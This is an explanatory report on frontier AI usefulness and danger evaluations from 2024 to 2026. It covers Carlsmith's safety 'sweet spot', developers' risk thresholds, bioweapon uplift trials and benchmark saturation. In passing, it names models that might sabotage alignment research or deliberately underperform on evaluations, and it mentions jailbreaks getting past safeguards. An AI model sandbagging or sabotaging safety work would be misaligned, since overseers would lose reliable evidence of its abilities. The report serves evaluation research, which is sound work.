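# How useful and how dangerous frontier AI models were found to be, 2024–2026

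## The two thresholds and how each is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They include models from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini families. From 2024 through 2026, scientists, mathematicians and engineers adopted each new generation as a research tool. Meanwhile, developers and outside evaluators tested whether the models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems.

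Both activities bear on whether a model can be capable enough to help greatly with research, including AI safety research, before it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Some plans for managing advanced AI depend on this. Developers would build models up to the useful level, pause there for a while, and put large numbers of them to work on safety before going further. If the dangerous abilities come first or at the same time, there is no level at which developers can pause with models that are useful but not yet dangerous.

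### A range between useful and dangerous

*AI for AI safety*, a March 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes using the labor of frontier models to get better at handling the alignment problem (roughly, how to make very capable AI systems act as people intend), without waiting for human researchers to make radical progress on it. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI systems that are already safe to use help make the next, stronger systems safe to use through alignment research, risk evaluation, better cybersecurity and monitoring for rogue AI. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

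Carlsmith defines the "sweet spot" of AI development by two conditions. Frontier models must be able to radically improve how society handles AI risk, if people can elicit that ability. The countermeasures in place must also leave the models with no option of disempowering humanity. Better countermeasures, which AI labor can help build, raise the upper limit of the sweet spot. Carlsmith calls the range above that limit the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them choosing not to.

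A pause inside the range achieves more than an earlier one because the models can do useful safety work during it. Carlsmith does not treat this as decisive. Practicing restraint earlier might make later restraint easier, and if the plan is to race ahead and stop at the last moment, there is reason to doubt that anyone will stop.

Carlsmith is also unsure that the range exists. By the time models can help radically, they may already be able to disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. If the range does exist, capabilities may advance so fast that developers pass through it before they can use it. Even with enough time, people may fail to get the useful work out of the models. Developers might also be unable to tell that they are in the range, or might not spend enough on safety work while they are.

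Carlsmith's companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines the useful threshold more precisely. It adopts the term "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") for AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith expects AI systems capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of this research too, so somebody would probably have had systems of that quality for at least some time beforehand. This is a reason to expect a range between the two thresholds, but only when the danger is loss of control. A model could help a novice make a weapon with far less ability than a top alignment researcher has, so that danger could come before the research ability. Even if a model is capable of the research, people might not be able to get it done safely, because a model with aims of its own might sabotage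 the work or deliberately underperform.

In this report, the *usefulness threshold* is the level of capability at which a model greatly raises the amount or quality of research, compared with the same people working without it. The *danger threshold* is the level at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Neither can be observed directly, but people can observe how much research help models have given and what testers have concluded about the same models' dangerous abilities. The *gap* is the distance between those two observations, and it narrows when the danger findings catch up with the evidence of usefulness.

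Describing capability in "levels" simplifies it to a single scale. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI for AI safety* called this "obviously an oversimplification", though a reasonable one for a toy model. Real models are better at some tasks than others, and Carlsmith allows that different uses may have different ranges. Helping people coordinate, for example, might take less capability than doing alignment research. So there are several gaps, one for each pairing of a use with a danger.

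### Evidence of usefulness

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or automatic scoring, so anyone can run it on each new model and compare generations. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks, but not that a researcher with the model gets more done, because research also involves choosing problems, running experiments and noticing mistakes. Once models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one.

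Controlled trials directly measure how much a model helps. Experimenters assign people or tasks at random to a group with the model or a group without it, then compare the results. The difference is called *uplift*. These trials provide the best evidence that the model caused the improvement, but they are slow and expensive, and the model is often out of date by the time the trial ends.

Developers also survey their own staff about how much faster they work with AI. These surveys cover real work at full scale, but respondents have to guess how the same work would have gone without the model. The surveys also measure individual speed rather than the field's rate of progress, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double that rate.

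Another kind of evidence is a solved problem, such as a proof of a conjecture that people had failed to prove. Such a result is hard to dispute when others can check it, and it shows an ability beyond what any benchmark with known answers can test. But most failures are not made public, so solved problems show the best a model has done and little about how much it usually helps an ordinary researcher.

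How good this evidence can be depends on how easily people can judge the work. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: research where the only question is whether some number went up; "normal science", including mathematics, which has established ways of checking results; and conceptual research, where people have little to go on except thinking about it. Much alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual, and in conceptual work even a very helpful model would be hard to recognize as such. The evidence is therefore likely to be strongest for mathematics and engineering and weaker for part of alignment research, the field on which the strategic question depends.

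### Evidence of danger

Most published danger findings come from testing under developers' own safety policies, in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and says how it will test for them and respond. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve developers that have one.

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so testers use stand-ins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides these into two tiers. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests run on every covered model before release. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" are slower checks on the automated results. They include red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the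 model and judge how useful it is, and wet-lab studies, which are done in a physical biology laboratory. An uplift trial for danger has the same design as one for usefulness. Experimenters compare how people with the model and people without it do on the same tasks.

Incidents that happen outside of tests are another kind of evidence. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), information from monitoring after release feeds back into the risk assessment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, alongside test results, as a sign of growing risk. An incident proves that something can happen, but a lack of incidents is much weaker evidence that it can't, because safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried.

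Danger tests can understate or overstate the risk a model poses. They can understate its ability because the result depends on *elicitation*: the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get its best performance. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, and still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose. A high score can overstate the practical danger because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

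Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large wet-lab trial to settle the question, but the result was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the study ended. The company calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

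### What counts as dangerous

A catastrophe could come from *misuse*, where a person uses the model to do harm; *misaligned action*, where the model does harm that nobody asked for; or *accelerated AI research*, where models speed up AI development so much that new dangers arrive faster than people can find and contain them. The three largest policies cover these dangers unevenly.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
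|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the scarce experts that novel weapons require | *High*: meaningful help to novices with known threats. *Critical*: enabling experts to develop novel threats, or completing the whole process without people | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale; a lower "tracked" level for significant harm |
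| Misuse: hacking | No separate threshold | *High*: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. *Critical*: among other routes, exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Misaligned action | Plausible ability to carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | No threshold of its own; separate safeguards against a misaligned model | "Tracked" level: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out serious loss of human control |
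| Accelerated AI research | Replacing the company's researchers, or dramatic acceleration of AI progress | *High*: like a good mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. *Critical*: fully automated AI research | AI progress well above historical rates; separately, full automation of any team working on capabilities |

The companies define catastrophe differently. OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Two developers could therefore agree on what a model can do but differ on how close it is to being dangerous.

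Accelerated AI research is difficult to weigh against usefulness because the same capability makes a model both useful and dangerous. A model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable engineering assistant would is very useful for research, and it also meets the company's definition of the High level. For this danger, the gap tends to close as models improve at AI research, regardless of how their weapons or hacking capabilities change.

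### From test results to conclusions

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The original design was a set of if-then commitments, under which a developer had to have certain safeguards ready if its model passed a capability threshold. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow the recommendations unilaterally.

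In practice a developer reaches one of three conclusions about a model and a threshold.

- **Ruled out.** The model falls clearly short. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude this when the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds. Google treats the risk from a model that has reached none of its levels as acceptable.
- **Not ruled out.** The evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI's group can call for a deep dive. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, to catch a model that might reach one before the next full assessment. Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway, as it did in May 2025 with ASL-3, its stricter set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model.
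- **Crossed.** The developer concludes that the model has the capability.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had assessed earlier models at High. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring. By September 3, in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra*, it described Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level.

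Both thresholds require judgment. OpenAI describes its decision as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The burden of proof also differs, because people credit a model with usefulness when somebody has demonstrated it, while a danger finding can rest on a developer's failure to demonstrate safety. Some narrowing of the gap may therefore occur because tests can no longer rule out danger, without proof that the models have become able to cause a catastrophe.

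### Capability and residual risk

A model with a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous to release. Google makes this distinction most clearly. It assesses both *inherent* risk, the harm a model could contribute to without mitigations, and *residual* risk, which remains once the planned safeguards are in place. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and protecting its weights (the files that constitute the model) from theft. The remaining risk can also depend on who gets access and on what comparable models already offer. In its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic likewise assesses the risk that remains after its mitigations.

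OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold but still released it, with stronger protections. *Path to Astra* describes the company's plan to give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities first.

Developers' thresholds depend on what a model could do without safeguards, whereas a model leaves Carlsmith's range only when it could disempower humanity despite them. A model can therefore cross a developer's threshold and remain well within Carlsmith's range, in which case the safeguards keep it there. The gap, as defined here, concerns capability, so better safeguards can make a narrow gap easier to manage but do not widen it.

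### An invented example

Suppose a developer gives three successive models a test of research tasks and a test of hazardous knowledge, each scored out of 100.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research test | 30 | 55 | 75 |
| Hazard test | 45 | 60 | 75 |

If models become a great help to researchers at 50 on the research test, Model B is the first useful one. The number of useful models that come before a dangerous one then depends on where the danger threshold lies on the hazard test, even though the models' scores stay the same. If the threshold is 90, B is 30 points short of it and C is 15 short, so at 15 points per generation the developer has two generations of useful models before a dangerous one. If it is 65, B is only 5 points short and C is already past it. If it is 55, the first useful model is also a dangerous one.

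Suppose, more realistically, that the developer knows only that the danger threshold is between 65 and 90. It can rule out danger for B but not for C, which scored 75. Running the same test again will not help, because the developer is unsure where the threshold is. It would need a different kind of evidence, such as an uplift trial.

Real policies also contain this choice of thresholds. Under OpenAI's policy for biology, a model reaches the High level if it can help novices with known threats and the Critical level if it can help experts with novel ones. A model can be past High and far from Critical, so whether its gap looks closed or wide depends on which level the reader has in mind.

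## Modest research help and no measurable weapons uplift in 2024

At the start of 2024, two research groups published trials testing whether a chatbot made it easier to plan a biological attack than the internet alone did. Neither found a statistically significant difference. But both trials were small, and in one the models refused many of the questions, so the trials could have missed a real effect. Models that year were of limited use for research. They did well on short, well-defined tasks but couldn't keep a project going on their own.

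### Two trials of weapons planning

RAND, a US policy research organization, tested two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups and wrote attack plans. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of the models each. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, so a plan weak on either scored low overall.

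Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written with only the internet averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of these 12 plans reached 7, the minimum for "satisfactory".

Refusals probably affected this result. The first model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. The second refused less often, but its teams spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The trial therefore came closer to measuring the risk that remained with safeguards in place than the models' underlying ability.

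Partway through, RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety training. This team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of the exercise. But Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to the team's diligent reading of the academic literature. The plan's score also did not go through a round of expert discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

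OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) dealt with refusals more directly. Its trial included 50 biology experts, all with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version was a research model that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Participants worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers without knowing who had used the model.

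Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no time savings and judged none of the differences statistically significant.

The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals, so it doesn't establish that experts get more out of a model than students do. The students had the standard GPT-4, and some spent considerable time trying to get past its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

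### What a small trial can rule out

A null result means a trial found no clear effect. How informative that is depends on the trial's *statistical power*, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In a small trial, differences between participants can easily hide a modest benefit from the model.

The smallest gain that a trial with two equal groups will detect 80% of the time is roughly

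(z + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and z depends on how strict the significance test is. For a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the kind OpenAI used, z is 1.64. OpenAI had 25 people in each group. If s was 1.5 points (an assumption, for illustration), the smallest reliably detectable gain was about 1.05 points, which is more than the gain OpenAI observed in either group.

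The actual test was stricter. When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people would make 50 comparisons, each with a threshold of 0.1%. On the same assumption about s, the approximate chances of detecting a real gain would be:

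| Real gain in points | One comparison | Corrected for 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | under 1% |
| 0.88 | 67% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 67% |
| 2.0 | over 99% | 95% |

So the trial could probably have detected a gain of two points, but it would usually have missed a real gain of 0.88. OpenAI would have needed about 445 people in each group to detect a gain of 0.25 points 80% of the time, even if it made only one comparison.

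Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction because the results would have been significant without it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was true of total accuracy, if that had been the only thing it tested. It also pointed out that standard statistics are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. That doesn't justify picking out the one favorable comparison afterwards. The result is best read as weak evidence of a small benefit to experts, so "no significant uplift" does not mean "no uplift".

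RAND's trial had even fewer units to compare, because each team produced one plan. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest hindrance, but not with a benefit large enough to raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to a satisfactory score. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect from those particular models, refusals included.

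More participants would not have fixed the other problems. In OpenAI's trial, people who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh noted that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who found nothing. Both trials also tested only information and planning. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and hands-on expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. Larger wet-lab trials came later.

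### Ratings in the system cards

Developers also rated each major model before release and published the results in a system card or model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's 2024 ratings were Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the company could release only models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) rated the model's risk as Low for biological threats, hacking and autonomy, and borderline Medium for persuasion. Given ten attempts at each hacking-competition problem, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school problems, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It failed all 100 attempts at full tasks testing whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources, though it completed some of the steps. It often got stuck trying to fix its own simple mistakes.

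OpenAI's *o1-preview*, the next major release, was a partial exception to the year's null results. Released in September, it was the first OpenAI model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, OpenAI found it significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. OpenAI raised its risk rating for these weapons from Low to Medium. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, the company went no higher because such experts already know a great deal and the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. The ratings for hacking and autonomy stayed at Low.

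By the fall of 2024, a developer had reported measurable help with weapons planning, but only for the people who needed it least. "No measurable uplift" therefore describes the two January trials better than the whole year.

Anthropic's policy did not require the full set of tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, because the step up in training was too small, so the company voluntarily ran a smaller set. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the model had improved in risky areas but stayed under every warning score, all of which were set conservatively below the ASL-3 level. Anthropic classified it as ASL-2, one level lower, which it took to mean no risk of catastrophic harm. The testers used internal techniques to get answers without refusals, which could have hidden the model's abilities. Anthropic warned that this could still underestimate the abilities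 of a version trained never to refuse, because the tested model might hedge its answers.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release. They summarized the results in November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. On multiple-choice questions about biology research, the model mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when the US testers gave it bioinformatics software. It solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model.

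The institutes also found that jailbreaks routinely got past the model's safeguards. If the null result in RAND's trial depended partly on refusals, it may not hold for someone who knows how to avoid them.

### Research engineering and mathematics

The models improved quickly at coding. Anthropic's October *Model Card Addendum* reports that on an internal test of fixing bugs and adding features to real software, Claude 3 Opus solved 38% of problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64% and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%. The upgraded model could also operate a computer by looking at the screen, but it completed only 14.9% of everyday computer tasks under the standard step limit, compared with 72% for people.

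Research is harder to test because there is often no fixed right answer. METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, used seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making code run faster or finding good settings for training a model. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with attempts by AI agents, which are models that can run code and act on the results.

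With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The lead reversed because people and agents used the extra time differently. An agent could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so it tried many ideas while the person was still learning the problem. With more time, people learned from their earlier attempts and built on them. Agents gained little from it, and their best strategy was often to make many short, separate attempts and keep the best one.

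This suggests that an expert in 2024 could save time by giving an agent a small, well-defined problem, but not by handing over a week's research. Even the two-hour lead came on tasks with a clear score and quick feedback. Results on other tests were uneven. According to NIST's summary, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57% of the best human improvement on a set of model-training problems. GPT-4o had failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks.

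In mathematics, specialized systems were far ahead of the general-purpose models. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. They scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result, one point short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so there was little doubt they were correct. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

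The general-purpose models that most researchers could use were much weaker at this kind of work. Anthropic reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16.0% of the problems on its first try on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, an advanced high-school contest. In November, the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, and general-purpose models had not yet made mathematical discoveries.

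None of these tests measured how much models helped researchers, and some of the more direct evidence was anecdotal. An expert who tried GPT-4o on research-level quantum physics told OpenAI that the model was useful as "a more intelligent brainstorming partner".

### What observers concluded at the time

By the end of 2024, many researchers saw little immediate danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published studies and concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate biological risk. They pointed out that there was no comparison group with ordinary internet access in an early study that reported models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. They also argued that an attacker needs more than information, and that researchers should study the whole chain from intention to release.

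That last argument is stronger than their reading of the trials. Peppin and colleagues took the available evidence to suggest that models did not meaningfully add to the risk of an attack, but trials this small can't exclude a modest increase. Their table of uplift studies also ended with GPT-4 and Claude 3 and left out the o1-preview result. But RAND itself later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their claim and the result of RAND's earlier trial could both be true, because the claim is about what a model can explain, while the trial tested whether a model helped more than the internet did.

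There was less dispute about research. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated a model Medium for autonomy for the first time, because of its better coding and research engineering. The model still did poorly on tests designed to resemble real machine-learning research.

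## Models overtake experts on question benchmarks, late 2024 to 2025

In 2024, models still scored below human experts on many tests of scientific questions, which was one reason for reassurance. By the middle of 2025, the best models had passed the experts on most of the published biology tests that developers used. These tests had been evidence about both usefulness and danger, because a model that can't answer an expert's questions probably can't do much for a scientist or for someone making a weapon. Scores became much harder to interpret once models could answer the questions.

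### How four of the tests work

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.

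Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), it includes only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right. This selection favors experts, so their 65% score on the full test isn't a fair standard for a model's score on Diamond.

LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests models on the work of a biology research assistant, such as handling genetic sequences, designing protocols and interpreting figures. One part, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI questions whether the inserted errors resemble those people make in real laboratories, and points out that an attacker could simply get the correct protocol.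 LAB-Bench was already largely saturated when Epoch AI wrote this, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer options, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version was also approaching saturation by July 2026.

The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, is closer to laboratory practice. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience, other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

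SecureBio then gave each virologist a set of questions on the methods they had named as their areas of expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because those two scores cover different questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that virologist's set, and o3 outperformed 94% of them.

The experts scored only 22.1% in their own specialties partly because of how the test is scored. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). At 87% per statement, the score would be about 43%. On those assumptions, o3 could score twice as high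 as the experts with an advantage of only nine percentage points per statement.

The answer key is also a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at identifying it than expected. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data includes so much of what virologists collectively know. That would make a model comparable to a group of colleagues. Such a model would be useful to someone stuck on an experiment, but the result doesn't show that it is a better virologist than any one of those colleagues.

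Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is the broadest of the four tests, with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool by writing questions with short, checkable answers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Before submission, the organizers tested each question on several leading models. The models failed about 13,000 questions, and two rounds of expert review reduced these to the final set. Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety, also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. For the rest, another model compares each answer with the reference answer, so that a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count.

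### How the scores rose

The table shows several models' scores on three of these tests. The GPQA Diamond scores come from Vals AI. The exact virology scores come from SecureBio, and the approximate ones from Anterola and colleagues. The HLE scores come from Phan and colleagues, except for Claude Fable 5's, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Year | GPQA Diamond | Virology Capabilities Test | HLE |
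|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50% | about 30% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 59% | 33.6% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 2024 | 73% | – | 8.0% |
| o3 | 2025 | 84% | 43.8% | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 86% | about 41% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93% | about 52% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 93% | – | 55.5% |

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE, but the model could use tools.

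HLE's starting scores were very low partly because the organizers had kept only questions that models got wrong. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero would therefore mean little. The later rise, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put at 30 percentage points in a single year, is too large to explain this way.

Models could outperform experts on the virology test much earlier than people realized. SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median virologist on the test's troubleshooting questions was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, before the test existed. The published evidence at the time was reassuring, because two trials of attack planning had found no significant benefit from older models one month earlier.

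### Saturation and validity

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A benchmark can saturate below 100%, for instance because some answers in its key are wrong.

The top models' scores on GPQA Diamond are too close to rank reliably. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 95.45%, and the third-placed model is one and a half questions behind. The test has 198 questions, so the margin of error at that level is about three percentage points either way, and fifteen models are within three points of the top. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index of model ability in September.

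A test can also become useless as a warning before it is saturated. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the virology test as saturated because the model had passed the expert score of 22.1%. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Epoch AI was right on the usual definition of saturation, and the test can still be used to compare models. But once models had passed the expert score, the test could no longer show that they were less capable than a virologist.

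A separate problem is *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A test can separate models perfectly and still measure a different ability from the one that matters. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. About half of the papers did not discuss validity.

### What a good score leaves out

All four tests use questions with known answers, which automatic scoring requires, so they leave out the open-ended part of research. Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy on their test "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

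The tasks are also short. A model answers a single question, while a biology project can take months, with each step depending on earlier ones. If a project has 20 steps and the model has a 90% chance of giving good advice on each, the chance that all of its advice is good is only about 12%. The odds are better in real projects because people notice failures and try again, but these tests don't measure those skills either.

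Question benchmarks do not test hands-on skill. A virologist has to recognize healthy cells, handle samples without contaminating them and repeat a delicate procedure consistently. Epoch AI calls this *somatic* tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. A written question can test whether a model knows what usually goes wrong in a procedure, but not whether a beginner who has been told the answer could carry out the procedure. Epoch AI thinks skeptics may overstate this obstacle, because the virologists it cites do not rank it far above other bottlenecks and some tacit knowledge can be put into words.

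Comparisons with experts tend to favor the model. The baseline measures what individual virologists could do with the internet. In ordinary work, a virologist with a failed experiment would also show the images to several colleagues, look through old notebooks and try something else the next day. The comparison can reasonably test whether a model knows more than a single specialist does, but not whether a working laboratory would gain much from having it.

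Users may fail to get the help a model can give. Experts wrote the virology questions, and they included the details that matter and left out most of those that don't. A beginner might not notice the important detail, or might describe the problem too badly for even an excellent model to give the right advice. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to ask a sensible question, and that the test covers the points where people are then likely to get stuck.

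Finally, some test questions may have leaked into the models' training data, in which case a model could reproduce an answer it could not work out. *EvalSafetyGap* cites several surveys that warn of this. HLE has a private set of questions, held back partly to detect it. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of private test material in its index to 40% to make the index harder to game.

But leakage probably doesn't explain most of the rise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation. If models were mainly memorizing answers, private tests should have taken much longer to saturate. Epoch AI also compared developers' GPQA scores with independent runs and found that most agreed closely. This suggests that developers weren't generally exaggerating their scores, but it isn't evidence against leakage, because the independent runs used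 the same questions.

### Why low scores were more informative

The knowledge these tests measure is necessary but not sufficient for many kinds of scientific help. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a model can't do much, provided the testers got its best performance out of it. A high score removes only one reason to think the model is limited. Epoch AI likewise argues that, for biological risk, poor performance is a good sign but good performance is highly ambiguous.

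The size of the difference depends on how many harmless models also do well. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score | dangerous) / P(score | harmless)

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model could greatly help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that a model with that ability would do well on a biology test 98% of the time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

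| Share of harmless models that do well | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 33% |
| 95% | 9% | 21% |

While half of the harmless models still fail a benchmark, a low score nearly rules out danger and a high score gives some reason for concern. Once almost every model does well, a high score barely changes the estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous, and hardly any models score low enough to provide reassurance.

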